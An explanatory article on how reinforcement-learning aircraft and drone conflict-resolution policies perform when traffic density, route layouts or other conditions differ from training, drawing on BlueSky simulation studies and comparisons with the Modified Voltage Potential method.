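# How learned aircraft conflict resolvers perform outside their training scenarios

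## How a learned conflict resolver is trained and what can change afterwards

Aircraft conflict resolution is the task of changing an aircraft's speed, heading or altitude to keep it a minimum distance from other aircraft. A conflict is a predicted breach of that distance, and a loss of separation is an actual one. Air traffic controllers do this for airliners today. Researchers have trained neural networks to do it in simulation, both for crowded airliner sectors and for the delivery drones and electric air taxis that companies want to fly over cities. Many of these networks almost always keep aircraft apart in the scenarios they trained on. In service they would encounter different traffic, different weather and worse data, and a failure can kill people.

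Tactical conflict resolution, which takes place in flight, is the second of three safeguards. The first, strategic deconfliction, arranges routes and departure times before take-off so that flights should not meet. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) notes that planning alone can guarantee safe separation but significantly reduces efficiency. Flights also do not go exactly to plan, so the tactical layer works from the current positions and speeds of aircraft. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces*, put its typical time frame at 60 to 180 seconds for aircraft that separate themselves. If tactical resolution fails, collision-avoidance equipment on board (TCAS, or the newer ACAS X) issues a last-moment instruction to climb or descend. The safeguards are meant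 to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), a much closer approach than a loss of separation. The NMAC threshold differs between studies.

The minimum distance between aircraft also varies. It is about 5 nautical miles for crewed aircraft and typically 50 to 200 m for drones (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*).

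The number of aircraft in drone traffic also makes central control difficult. A central controller has to watch every pair of aircraft, and N aircraft form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten aircraft and 4,950 for a hundred. Each aircraft in a group of a hundred has only 99 others to watch. Hoekstra and Ellerbroek (2021), in *Aerial Robotics*, use this count to argue that very dense traffic needs decentralised separation, in which each aircraft resolves its own conflicts. Much of the work on learned resolvers takes this approach.

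### The closest point of approach

The usual test for a conflict is a short piece of geometry. Call the aircraft that has to decide the ownship, and any other aircraft near it an intruder. Suppose that both hold their present course and speed. Let x be the intruder's position relative to the ownship, and let v be the ownship's velocity minus the intruder's velocity. The two aircraft are nearest when the line between them is at right angles to v. Hoekstra and Ellerbroek derive from this the time T to the closest point of approach and the distance D at that moment:

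T = (x · v) / |v|²

D = |x − T v|

There is a conflict if D is smaller than the minimum distance and the breach would begin within the look-ahead time. Some papers subtract the velocities in the opposite order and put a minus sign in front of T, which gives the same result. *Solution space path planning* (2026) also covers two special cases. If the two velocities are identical, the distance never changes and T is set to zero. If T is zero or negative, the aircraft are moving apart or holding their distance, so the present distance is the smallest.

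Suppose a drone is flying east at 20 m/s, and an intruder 1,000 m ahead and 60 m to the left is flying west at the same speed. With east as the first coordinate and north as the second, x is (1,000, 60) and v is (20, 0) − (−20, 0) = (40, 0). The drones are closest after T = 40,000 / 1,600 = 25 seconds, when the distance D between them is the length of (1,000, 60) − 25 × (40, 0) = (0, 60), which is 60 m. This is a conflict under a 100 m limit but not under a 50 m limit, although an error of little more than 10 m in the intruder's reported sideways position could reverse the result for the 50 m limit. With the 100 m limit, the loss of separation would begin when the drones had √(100² − 60²) = 80 m of relative travel left before their closest point. They would cover that distance in 2 seconds at a closing speed of 40 m/s, so the loss of separation would last from second 23 to second 27.

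The calculation assumes that no aircraft turns or changes speed. It is therefore simple and doesn't depend on flight plans, but it misses conflicts that later manoeuvres create.

Modified Voltage Potential (MVP) is a hand-written method that builds on this geometry, and researchers often use it as the baseline for learned resolvers. It derives from a 1994 article by Eby of Lincoln Laboratory and is modelled on the way charged particles repel each other. MVP changes the ownship's velocity to move it away from where the intruder will be at the closest point of approach, by just enough to restore the minimum distance. In the example, the drones are on course to pass 40 m short of the 100 m limit in 25 seconds, so MVP adds a sideways velocity of about 40 / 25 = 1.6 m/s to the right. If the intruder also runs MVP, it makes the mirror-image change, and the two pass about 140 m apart. They don't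 need to exchange messages. Each calculates its change as if the other will do nothing, so the pair stays safe even if one fails to respond.

With several intruders, MVP computes a velocity change for each and adds the changes together. Hoekstra and Ellerbroek describe each change as the shortest way out of the conflict, but Rahman and colleagues distinguish MVP from a true minimum-change method, although the two often give similar answers.

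### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the researcher supplies a simulator and a scoring system instead of a rule of this kind, and a training algorithm finds the manoeuvres by trial and error. The result is a policy, which *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) defines as a mapping from the agent's state to a distribution over the possible actions.

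Training repeats one cycle many times. The simulator produces an observation, a set of numbers that describes the traffic. The policy turns the observation into an action, such as "slow down". The simulator moves all the aircraft forward by a few seconds, then returns a new observation and a single number, the reward. When the simulated encounter ends, the simulator starts another. The algorithm uses many of these cycles to identify which actions led to better rewards than expected, then adjusts the network's weights to make those actions more likely.

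Much of this training runs in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology. It models conventional aircraft and drones, and can run faster than real time. *BlueSky-Gym*, by Groot, Leto and colleagues, adds seven standard training environments to the simulator, including a sector full of crossing traffic and a merge towards a runway.

In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) trained one network for 100,000 episodes, running 30 copies of BlueSky in parallel. Each simulated airliner takes an action every 12 seconds, and an episode ends when every aircraft has left the sector. All the aircraft share the network, but each applies it to its own observation. Training updates the shared weights using the experience of all the aircraft.

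Everything the policy learns about good and bad flying comes from the reward. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, publish theirs in full, for delivery drones in a simulated suburb of Dallas. Apart from small penalties near the speed limits, a drone receives:

- −1 for an NMAC, here an approach within 100 m, which also removes both drones from the simulation;
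- a penalty that grows from 0 to 0.1 as the gap to an intruder shrinks from 500 m to 100 m;
- −0.0001 for any step on which it does not hold its speed, and a further −0.00001 if the action differs from the last one;
- −0.0001 for every 3-second step in the air, and −1 if it is still flying after 18 minutes;
- +0.1 for arriving within 50 m of its destination.

The algorithm maximises the expected sum of these rewards over a flight, giving later ones slightly less weight. Brittain and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a penalty ten decisions ahead (two minutes in their simulation) still counts for about 90% of its value. A policy can therefore learn to slow down well before an intersection.

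Two training algorithms are common in this field, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), collects a batch of experience with the current policy, makes several passes over it and then collects a fresh batch. Its scoring formula removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, often a fifth, because larger changes can ruin a policy that was working. SAC, introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), stores and reuses old experience, which reduces the simulation time needed. It also rewards randomness, so the policy keeps trying alternatives for longer.

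### What the policy receives and what it can do

A typical observation contains the ownship's speed and heading and the relative position and velocity of a few intruders. The sector environment in BlueSky-Gym uses three numbers for the ownship and seven for each intruder, so an observation with five intruders has 38 numbers.

In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei (2026) describe every intruder from the ownship's point of view. Their policy receives the intruder's bearing, its distance from the loss-of-separation boundary (5 nautical miles by default) and from the NMAC boundary (500 feet), and its relative velocity along and across the line between the aircraft. For the two drones in the example, the relative velocity would be 39.9 m/s along the line and 2.4 m/s across it. In an exactly head-on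 approach, the values would be 40 and 0. The policy therefore has to distinguish a 60 m miss from a collision course by the small velocity across the line and an equally small difference in bearing.

Other designs define the observation in terms of a route map. Brittain and colleagues give each aircraft's position as a route identifier and a distance to the end of the route. They include an intruder only if it is on the same route, or if it is on a conflicting route and has not yet reached the intersection. This keeps irrelevant traffic out of the calculation, but the observation cannot describe an aircraft that is not on a route.

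The number of intruders varies, but a plain network takes an input of fixed size. In *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (Brittain and Wei, 2019), the policy received only the N closest relevant aircraft. Later designs add an attention layer, which weights all the intruders by learned importance and compresses them into a list of fixed length.

The resolver usually chooses from a few simple actions. Aziz and Wei let it raise the airspeed by 5 knots, lower it by 5 knots, or hold it. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023) adds vertical manoeuvres to speed changes, and several BlueSky-Gym environments use heading and speed. The available actions limit which conflicts can be resolved. In the worked example, changing speed would not help because the drones fly along parallel lines 60 m apart, and slowing down only delays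 the moment they pass. A speed-only policy is useful only where routes cross or merge, because arriving earlier or later can then keep the aircraft apart.

In real flight, the numbers in the observation would come mostly from radio broadcasts, which airliners and many smaller aircraft send using Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). According to *Ins and Outs*, a guide from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, an aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its GPS location, altitude and ground speed to ground stations and other aircraft once per second.

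Remote ID is the counterpart for drones. The FAA's *Drone Remote Identification* lists what a drone with built-in equipment sends by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or similar radio from take-off to shutdown: its identity, location, altitude, velocity and emergency status, the position of its control station, and a timestamp. The US regulation, 14 CFR Part 89, requires the drone to send at least one message per second and to send each position within a second of its measurement. The drone's reported altitude must be within 150 feet of its true altitude 95% of the time.

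ADS-B and Remote ID broadcast what an aircraft has computed about itself, and no outside instrument checks it. An aircraft without a transmitter is missing from an observation built on these broadcasts, and one that reports a faulty position appears in the wrong place.

### Five things that can differ from training

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it is used in. For a conflict resolver, this shift can arise at five points.

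The mix of situations can change after training. Traffic may be denser or thinner, routes may cross at other angles, or there may be no routes. Groot and colleagues warn that a policy trained on a fixed set of scenarios can memorise a sequence of actions, so their environments generate each episode at random. The researcher still sets limits on the random generation, such as the number of aircraft and the size of the airspace, and traffic beyond those limits remains new to the policy.

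Aircraft may also move differently than they did in training. Brittain and colleagues simulated only Airbus A320s, with that type's range of speeds. A strong wind, a different aircraft type or a pilot who takes ten seconds to respond changes the effect of an action. The same advisory can then produce a different result, even when the observation resembles those seen in training.

The information a policy receives can also differ from training. Aziz and Wei assume accurate positions and error-free communication, and Sharifi and colleagues assume that nearby drones share their data openly. Real position reports contain errors, and some messages arrive late or not at all. The policy then responds to false or incomplete information, even though the traffic itself may be exactly as in training.

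The other aircraft make their own decisions, which may differ from those they made in the simulator. When one network controls every aircraft in training, the policy adapts to neighbours that react as it would. In BlueSky-Gym, the other aircraft instead follow fixed logic, which a policy can learn to exploit. Over a real city, neighbours may run a competitor's software, and Sharifi and colleagues note that companies do not share their policies. Neighbours may also have human pilots. Some may be non-cooperative, meaning they do not share their position or intent, or do not help resolve the conflict.

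Last, an attacker may alter the numbers that reach the network or feed an aircraft false satellite signals. Many random errors do not change the action the policy chooses, but an attacker can search for one that does. A policy that tolerates a given amount of noise may therefore still fail under a deliberate change of the same size.

A training score gives little information about any of these, because it is an average over flights that one simulator produced under one set of assumptions about traffic, motion, data and neighbours. Researchers do test on new episodes. Brittain and colleagues, for example, evaluate each finished policy on 200 episodes not used in training. New episodes from the same simulator can reveal that a policy has memorised its training runs, but they cannot show what happens when one of the simulator's assumptions fails, because they share all of them.

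The score is also a poor measure of safety within the simulator. In the reward used by Sharifi and colleagues, a drone loses 1 point whether it runs out of time or has an NMAC, so two policies with equal scores could have quite different safety records. Rare failures also have little effect on the score. If one flight in 10,000 ends in an NMAC, the penalty lowers the average score per flight by 0.0001, the same amount a drone loses for a single step of speeding up or slowing down. Groot and colleagues advise against using reward as the main performance measure in future experiments and suggest counts such as the number of intrusions, their word for losses of separation.

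The network also returns an action for any list of numbers, including lists unlike any in training, and training did not directly test those actions. They may still be good. For example, a policy that has learned to give way early to closing traffic could continue to do so at twice the density, but its training score cannot be used to determine whether it will. MVP is not trained on traffic, but it also depends on accurate positions and on the assumption that aircraft fly straight. A fair test therefore changes one condition at a time for both the learned policy and MVP, and counts losses of separation and NMACs for each.

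## Drone policies trained at one traffic density and tested at another

Traffic density, the number of aircraft in a given area, is the simplest of these conditions to vary. Over a city it would vary by hour and district, so a policy would often have to work at a density it wasn't trained at. Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, trained drone policies at several densities and compared them with a geometric method derived from MVP. A policy trained in sparse traffic failed in dense traffic, but one trained in extremely dense traffic did well at most lower densities.

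### A climb through cruising traffic

The experiments use a disc of simulated airspace in BlueSky, 3 km in radius and 800 feet high. It has 16 layers, each 50 feet deep and open only to drones flying within one 45° range of headings. Eight layers cover the full compass, so the 16 form two sets, the lower for short flights and the upper for long ones. Drones within a layer fly in similar directions and approach each other slowly. Much of the risk arises when a drone changes layers and has to pass through traffic on other headings.

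A drone entering the measured area has a 5% chance of receiving a new target layer in the other set. The policy controls only these drones. The rest cruise at 10 m/s on a constant heading and never give way, so the results depend almost entirely on the climbing or descending drones. Two drones lose separation when they are within 50 m of each other horizontally and less than one layer apart vertically. The test densities run from 25 aircraft per square nautical mile, where the disc holds 206 drones at any moment and about 10 are changing layer, to 300, where it holds 2,473 and 124 are changing layer.

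At each step the policy receives 31 numbers: four about the ownship and nine about each of three intruders. The simulator picks the intruders from the drones within 556 m horizontally that fly between the ownship's altitude and its target altitude. It selects drones that are already too close first, then those in conflict, then those with the earliest closest point of approach. The list has the same length at every density, so a policy trained at one density can run unchanged at another, but in dense traffic the list omits most of the neighbours.

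The policy then sets the vertical speed and adjusts the horizontal speed and heading. The drone can move towards its target layer at up to 5 m/s or hold its altitude, but it cannot reverse. Its horizontal speed stays between 5 and 15 m/s. The reward is −0.25 per time step for every drone within the minimum distance, and zero otherwise. It includes no bonus for arriving or penalty for waiting.

The geometric method resolves conflicts the way MVP does, but only drones changing layers use it. It intervenes when it detects a conflict, and otherwise the drone flies straight to the target layer. The learned policy controls the drone at every step, so it can also steer away from crowded areas before any conflict exists.

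### Results when training and test density match

Groot and colleagues first trained a separate policy for each of the six densities and tested it at the same density. The table gives the average number of losses of separation per 1,000 changes of layer.

| Density (aircraft per square nautical mile) | Geometric method | Learned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.64 | 4.97 | +87.5% |
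| 50 | 2.77 | 5.17 | +86.3% |
| 100 | 7.73 | 6.40 | −17.3% |
| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 | −2.5% |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 | +12.3% |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 | −29.9% |

From the lowest density to the highest, the rate of losses of separation rises about thirteenfold for the geometric method and about fivefold for the learned policy. The percentages overstate the gap in sparse traffic. At density 25, the learned policy has 2.3 more losses of separation per 1,000 manoeuvres than the geometric method, and at 300 it has 10.5 fewer.

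Between those ends, the learned policy is ahead at 100, almost level at 150 and behind again at 200. Each row uses a policy from a different training run, and training runs vary by chance. The table gives averages without the spread over repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of this variation is due to chance. The two ends of the table suggest that the learned method copes better with rising density, but the figures do not identify a density at which it overtakes the geometric method.

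The learned policy may do worse partly because its reward penalizes every time step spent too close to another aircraft, whereas the table reports how many times aircraft lost separation. A policy can therefore improve its reward by shortening each loss of separation without preventing any. Groot and colleagues note that the learned policies compare better with the geometric method on reward than on the number of losses of separation.

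The learned policies also ran into more conflicts than the geometric method did. The reward doesn't favour small manoeuvres, and a large change of course takes a drone across the paths of more neighbours. The geometric method's weakness is that it looks for a single velocity change that clears the conflict, and fewer such changes remain as the airspace fills. Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a domino effect, in which one avoidance manoeuvre sets off further conflicts.

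### Policies trained at 25, 300 and 2,000

In their second experiment, Groot and colleagues ran policies trained at densities of 25, 300 and 2,000 aircraft per square nautical mile at each of the six test densities. At 2,000, the disc would hold about 16,500 drones. They chose that density to make training harder, not as a forecast of traffic.

As density increased, the policy trained at 25 had a much higher rate of losses of separation than the other two. The policies trained at 300 and 2,000 performed about equally up to a test density of 150. Beyond that, the one trained at 2,000 was better, even at 300, where the other had trained. It also beat the geometric method at most densities, but the two had similar rates at 50 and below. When it lost separation at those low densities, the drones came closer together than when it lost separation in denser traffic.

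More crowded traffic is harder for any method, so a rise in failures at high density does not by itself prove that a policy has failed to transfer. In *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) tested an airliner speed policy at densities above and below its training density, and the policy did worse in the denser traffic. But they had also changed the routes and had no policy trained for the dense case to compare it with. The Delft experiment does allow that comparison, because the policies trained at 300 and 2,000 flew through the same traffic as the one trained at 25. They had fewer losses of separation, so the difficulty of the traffic alone cannot explain the failure of the policy trained at 25.

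A likely cause, based on the flight data, is that the policy trained at 25 climbed and descended more slowly as density rose, so it took longer to complete each change of layer. Groot and colleagues conclude that it had learned to loiter between layers until the way was clear. Its reward did not penalize delay, and waiting is safe in nearly empty layers.

A rough calculation shows how quickly waiting becomes unsafe as traffic density rises. It assumes that traffic is spread evenly over the 16 layers and that a drone lingers in one of them while others pass it at a relative speed of 10 m/s. If no drone reacts, another comes within 50 m about once every 37 minutes at density 25, every 3 minutes at 300, and every 27 seconds at 2,000. A policy trained at 2,000 would almost immediately receive a penalty for loitering.

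The policy trained at 25 also flew faster horizontally than the others at every density. Groot and colleagues describe the policies trained in denser traffic as potentially more cautious. Those policies had fewer conflicts and fewer losses of separation, although the reward has no term for conflicts. In crowded airspace, each avoidance manoeuvre is likely to create another conflict, so a policy can reduce its penalties by staying out of conflicts altogether.

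### Why dense training carries over better than sparse training

A policy learns to avoid losses of separation by training on steps in which one occurs or nearly occurs. In sparse traffic almost every step is uneventful, so the training algorithm adjusts the network mostly on data in which any action earns the same reward of zero. Groot and colleagues treat this as data imbalance, a known machine-learning problem in which an algorithm becomes biased towards the most common type of example.

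The table gives a rough idea of the size of the imbalance. Assuming the same even spread of traffic, it shows how often a drone would find other drones within 50 m if it entered a layer at a random moment without trying to avoid them.

| Density | At least one drone within 50 m | At least two drones within 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 in 280 | 1 in 156,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 30 |

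Raising the density from 25 to 300 makes encounters with a single drone about 12 times as common and encounters with two at once about 140 times as common, because the frequency of double encounters grows with the square of the density. In the training runs that Groot and colleagues plot, learning levelled off after about 20,000 changes of layer. In that time, a policy trained at a density of 25 would meet very few double encounters, while one trained at 2,000 would meet them constantly.

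This also explains the asymmetry between the two directions. Dense traffic still contains encounters with a single intruder, so a policy trained there practices the situations that make up most of sparse traffic. A policy trained in sparse traffic gets hardly any practice with several intruders at once. The results for the policies trained at 300 and 2,000 fit this explanation. They performed equally well up to a density of 150, where most conflicts involve one intruder, and differed only at densities where conflicts with several intruders were common. Groot and colleagues conclude from this that the variety of dangerous situations in training matters as well as their number.

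The density around each aircraft seems to matter more than the total number of aircraft. *Generalizability of Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Unlabeled Motion Planning* (2024) tested a policy for coordinating ground robots, not aircraft, on groups of 20 to 500. When the density stayed constant, groups of all sizes covered their target positions at nearly the same pace. When the number stayed at 100 and the density varied, performance changed greatly. Some of that change is unrelated to learning, because robots that are further apart also have further to travel. The result still makes sense for a policy that reacts to neighbours, since each robot's surroundings are similar in a larger group at the same density.

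Dense training also leaves out situations that are common in sparse traffic, which may explain the weak results at densities of 25 and 50. The area in which the Delft policy looks for intruders would contain an average of 35 drones per layer at a density of 2,000, but fewer than 0.5 at 25. A policy trained at 2,000 would therefore almost always have had three intruders in its observation. In sparse traffic it would often have fewer, an input it had rarely or never seen. Groot and colleagues did not test this explanation. They report the reversal as unexplained and suggest that a policy trained in dense traffic may be usable only above some minimum density.

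### Training on a mixture of densities

An alternative to training at either extreme is to train on a range of densities, as Aziz and Wei do. They argue that a policy optimised for moderate traffic may be unsafe in dense traffic and too cautious in light traffic, so they draw the number of aircraft at random between 1 and 20 in each training episode. Performance still varied with density. In the training layout, their best policy accumulated about 2 minutes of lost separation per episode with up to five aircraft present, and more than an hour (summed over all pairs) with eleven or more.

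*Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025) studies air taxis that change altitude and varies demand between 0 and 15 aircraft per route. After training on 10 to 15 random traffic scenarios, the policy performed almost equally well on those scenarios and new ones. The new scenarios came from the same range, so the result does not show how the policy would perform with 30 aircraft on a route. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) uses a curriculum that moves from sparse to dense traffic. None of these three works compares its mixture with training at one very high density, so the recommendation from Delft has not yet been tested against the most obvious alternative.

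Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Comparing attention-based methods with long short-term memory for state encoding*, later followed their own advice in an airliner task. They placed 20 aircraft in sectors of about 10,000 km² and required them to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. Circles of that radius around the aircraft would cover more than half the sector if they did not overlap. They chose this unusually high density partly because losses of separation are so rare in normal traffic. With their best network, losses of separation averaged 0.61 per episode over 100 episodes, compared with about 20 when every aircraft flew straight to its destination. They did not test the trained policies at other densities.

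The same runs show that training in dense traffic makes dangerous events common only for a time, because they become rare again as the policy improves. The reward in this task also penalised flying off course, so more of the remaining gain in reward then comes from reducing detours. The best network had its fewest losses of separation around episode 2,150 but its highest reward around episode 4,250, by which time it was flying straighter routes and losing separation more often.

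### Traffic that reacts, gathers or converges

The cruising drones in the 2024 experiments never react, so one avoidance manoeuvre cannot set off a chain of others through the traffic. Both drones in an encounter make decisions only when both are changing layers. Groot and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to problems with essentially one decision-maker.

An older study, *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2019), simulated traffic in which every aircraft reacts to the others. It tested a collision-avoidance system that looks up its advisories in a precomputed table for encounters with one intruder. When there are several intruders, the system scores each possible turn by the intruder for which that turn is worst. At 40 take-offs per square kilometre per hour, the system had 8.2 NMACs (here, approaches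 within 150 m) per 1,000 flight hours, compared with 57.6 with no avoidance. At 60 take-offs, it had 92.3, about as many as the 85.5 with no avoidance, and its routes were 7.7 times the direct distance. Each detour kept aircraft in the air for longer and led them into new encounters, which caused further detours.

Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to correct the table's scores, using encounters with up to four intruders. The corrected system alerted less readily, and at 60 take-offs it had 17.4 NMACs per 1,000 flight hours on routes 1.6 times the direct distance. That rate is far better than the table's alone, but more than three times the corrected system's rate at 40 take-offs. A hand-designed method can therefore also collapse above a certain density, and tests at lower densities may show little sign of it. The Delft experiment could not produce such a collapse, because its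 cruising traffic takes no detours.

The Delft study also spread its traffic evenly, but Groot and colleagues expect real drone traffic to form hotspots. Ribeiro (2023) likewise points out in *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* that designers often assume uniform traffic when real traffic is uneven. A city averaging 25 drones per square nautical mile could have several hundred around a parcel depot. Based on the Delft results, training at the city-wide average would be a poor choice for the depot. Groot and colleagues leave to future work whether a single policy can handle both places in one flight.

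The advantage of learning in dense traffic may not extend to other tasks either. In her own experiments, Ribeiro found that reinforcement learning could not yet outperform geometric methods at resolving conflicts, which she attributes to the precision of the geometric methods' manoeuvres. Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one central network to guide ten drones at once towards a shared landing approach. The network reduced losses of separation compared with no intervention and landed the drones faster than MVP, but MVP was safer because the network did very badly in a few unusual scenarios. The comparison was not quite even, since the network issued commands every 50 seconds and MVP every 10.

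## Policies moved to route layouts they were not trained on

A route layout describes where tracks through a sector cross or merge, at what angles, and where aircraft turn. Layouts differ between sectors, and a new landing site or a closed area can quickly change one. Aziz and Wei argue that learned resolvers often overfit to the airspace they were trained in, so a policy trained on one layout may fail on another.

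A policy can overfit in this way if its observation contains the aircraft's location. Suppose two routes always cross 50 nautical miles before the sector exit. The observation includes a route identifier and the distance to the end of the route, as in the design by Brittain and colleagues. Every aircraft 60 miles from the exit is 10 miles short of the crossing. The network could avoid many penalties by slowing aircraft on one route at that distance, while largely ignoring how they are moving relative to aircraft on the other route. If a planner moves the crossing 20 miles upstream, aircraft pass it before the network slows them. Random arrival times don't prevent this memorisation, because the crossing stays in the same place in every training episode.

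### Relative positions, a flexible network and random crossings

Aziz and Wei therefore leave coordinates, compass heading and route identifiers out of the policy's observation. The policy receives the relative positions and velocities of intruders, the ownship's airspeed, and the difference between that airspeed and the desired speed.

Measuring an intruder's bearing relative to the ownship's heading makes the observation independent of the layout's orientation. If the ownship is heading 030° and an intruder is at a compass bearing of 050°, the intruder is 20° to the right of the nose. Rotating the whole layout by 90° changes the heading to 120° and the bearing to 140°, but the intruder is still 20° to the right. The policy therefore doesn't have to learn each kind of encounter separately for every compass direction.

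Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2023) compared absolute and relative observations in *Using Relative State Transformer Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained four networks to guide 20 aircraft through randomly generated sectors. Two were transformers, which use attention to combine information from any number of aircraft. The transformer with relative observations performed significantly better than the one with absolute observations.

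The Delft researchers attribute the difference to how attention works. A standard transformer reduces the relation between two aircraft to a single weight, then uses the weights to add up the aircraft's absolute states. This sum loses most of the information about how the two aircraft are placed relative to each other. The Delft version first converts every state to the ownship's point of view. For N aircraft this takes N − 1 times as many attention calculations, or 19 times as many for 20 aircraft. All four networks trained on sectors from one generator, and the comparison used their best results during training. The comparison therefore shows that relative observations help a policy learn in varied airspace, but not that they help it move to a different kind of airspace.

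Aziz and Wei also use a transformer. It turns each intruder's data into a token, a list of 128 numbers, and adds one token for the ownship. The attention layer updates every token with a weighted mixture of the others, and the network computes an action from the ownship's token. The same network can run with no intruders or with twenty, without a fixed limit or dummy entries for missing aircraft.

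That flexibility doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the 2023 Delft experiment, a network using attention over all 20 aircraft did slightly worse than a plain network given only the three nearest. Groot and colleagues note in their 2025 comparison that two earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether attention works better than a recurrent network, which processes the aircraft one after another. Both studies used fixed airways and allowed only speed changes.

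The last of the three remedies is to vary the training scenarios. Each episode takes place in a circular sector with a radius of about 30 nautical miles, where two routes cross at a random angle between 0° and 180° and traffic can fly in either direction along each route. The crossing angle and route positions keep changing, so a fixed rule such as "slow down here" is of little use.

Aziz and Wei trained networks with one, two and three transformer layers, three times each from different random starting points. Each run covered about 75 days of simulated traffic. Every second, the policy makes one small speed change or none. The aircraft are air taxis that can hover, so the speed can fall to zero, but they can't turn off their routes or change altitude to avoid each other. The reward favours flying near the desired speed when there is no conflict. In a conflict, the penalty grows as the predicted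 loss of separation gets closer. An NMAC, here an approach within 500 feet, carries a 100-point penalty.

### Results in three new layouts

Aziz and Wei then tested the policies, without further training, in three kinds of layout. In the merge layout, three routes converge at one point. The merge-and-crossing layout adds a four-way intersection downstream. The random-route layout represents airspace without fixed routes. Each of its routes joins two points on the sector boundary and turns once at a random place in between.

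The table compares the one-layer transformer, which Aziz and Wei consider their best network, with an earlier design by Brittain and Wei that uses attention alone. The figures are averages per episode. Time in loss of separation is a sum over all pairs of aircraft, so two pairs that are each too close for one minute add 120 seconds.

| Layout | Aircraft | Desired speed (knots) | NMACs, attention only | NMACs, transformer | Seconds in loss of separation, attention only | Seconds in loss of separation, transformer |
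|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (two random routes) | 1–20 | 60–120 | 0.081 | 0.005 | 2,191 | 1,016 |
| Merge | 1–20 | 110 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 225 | 30 |
| Merge and crossing | 1–20 | 110 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 556 | 97 |
| Random routes with a turn | 1–10 | 60–120 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 1,486 | 1,569 |

The transformer had fewer NMACs than the attention-only network in all four rows, and its aircraft spent less time in loss of separation in three of them. It also kept aircraft within 10 knots of their desired speed 70% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the attention-only network.

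The NMAC averages are based on very few events. The published means and standard deviations are consistent with 3,000 episodes per layout, with each NMAC counted once for each of the two aircraft. If that reading is right, the transformer had seven NMACs in the training layouts, one in the merge layout, none in the merge-and-crossing layout and five in the random-route layout. The attention-only network had about 120, 7, 15 and 18, in the same order.

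The largest gap between the two networks was in crowded training layouts. With 11 or more aircraft present, the attention-only network averaged 0.337 NMACs per episode and the transformer had none. But judging by the averages for each density band, only about 7% of the transformer's training-layout episodes, or roughly 220, were that crowded, which is too few to establish a low failure rate. At the transformer's NMAC rate with 6 to 10 aircraft, 220 episodes would produce about one NMAC, so having none could easily be luck.

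### Why the transformer did better in new layouts than in training

The transformer's time in loss of separation fell from about 17 minutes per episode in training to 30 seconds in the merge layout, and the attention-only network's time fell by a factor of nearly ten. An overfitted policy should do worse in a new layout. Both networks improved, most likely because the two structured layouts were easier than the training layouts for any policy.

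With 11 or more aircraft present, the transformer accumulated 4,060 seconds of lost separation in the training layouts, 79 in the merge layout and 215 in the merge-and-crossing layout, so lighter traffic does not explain why the new layouts were easier.

Differences in desired speed could explain much of the gap. In training, each aircraft had its own desired speed between 60 and 120 knots. In the structured tests, every aircraft had a desired speed of 110 knots, which removes most overtaking conflicts without any action by the policy. For example, if an air taxi with a desired speed of 120 knots enters a route ten minutes behind one flying at 60, it starts 10 nautical miles behind and gains a mile every minute, so it reaches the 5-mile limit after five minutes unless the policy slows it down. With the same ten-minute interval, two aircraft that both fly at 110 knots stay about 18 miles apart.

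Some training layouts may also be impossible to solve by changing speed, because the two routes can nearly overlap, with traffic flying in opposite directions. Merging routes don't have this problem.

The random-route layout has both mixed speeds and routes that can meet at any angle, and both networks spent far more time in loss of separation there than in the structured layouts. The transformer spent more time in loss of separation than it had in training, while the attention-only network spent about a third less. Aziz and Wei changed the layout and the speeds together, so their results can't show how much each contributed. Rerunning the two structured layouts with desired speeds of 60 to 120 knots would separate the two effects.

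Aziz and Wei also rotated the structured layouts by a random angle in each test episode. This does not make the task harder for the transformer, because its observation is the same at every angle.

The random-route layout never had more than ten aircraft, so its average understates its difficulty. With seven or more aircraft present, the transformer accumulated 3,626 seconds of lost separation, compared with 1,120 seconds in training layouts with six to ten aircraft. The transformer's observation does not include the next turn of the ownship or the intruders, and the two training routes appear to have been straight, which may partly explain the difference.

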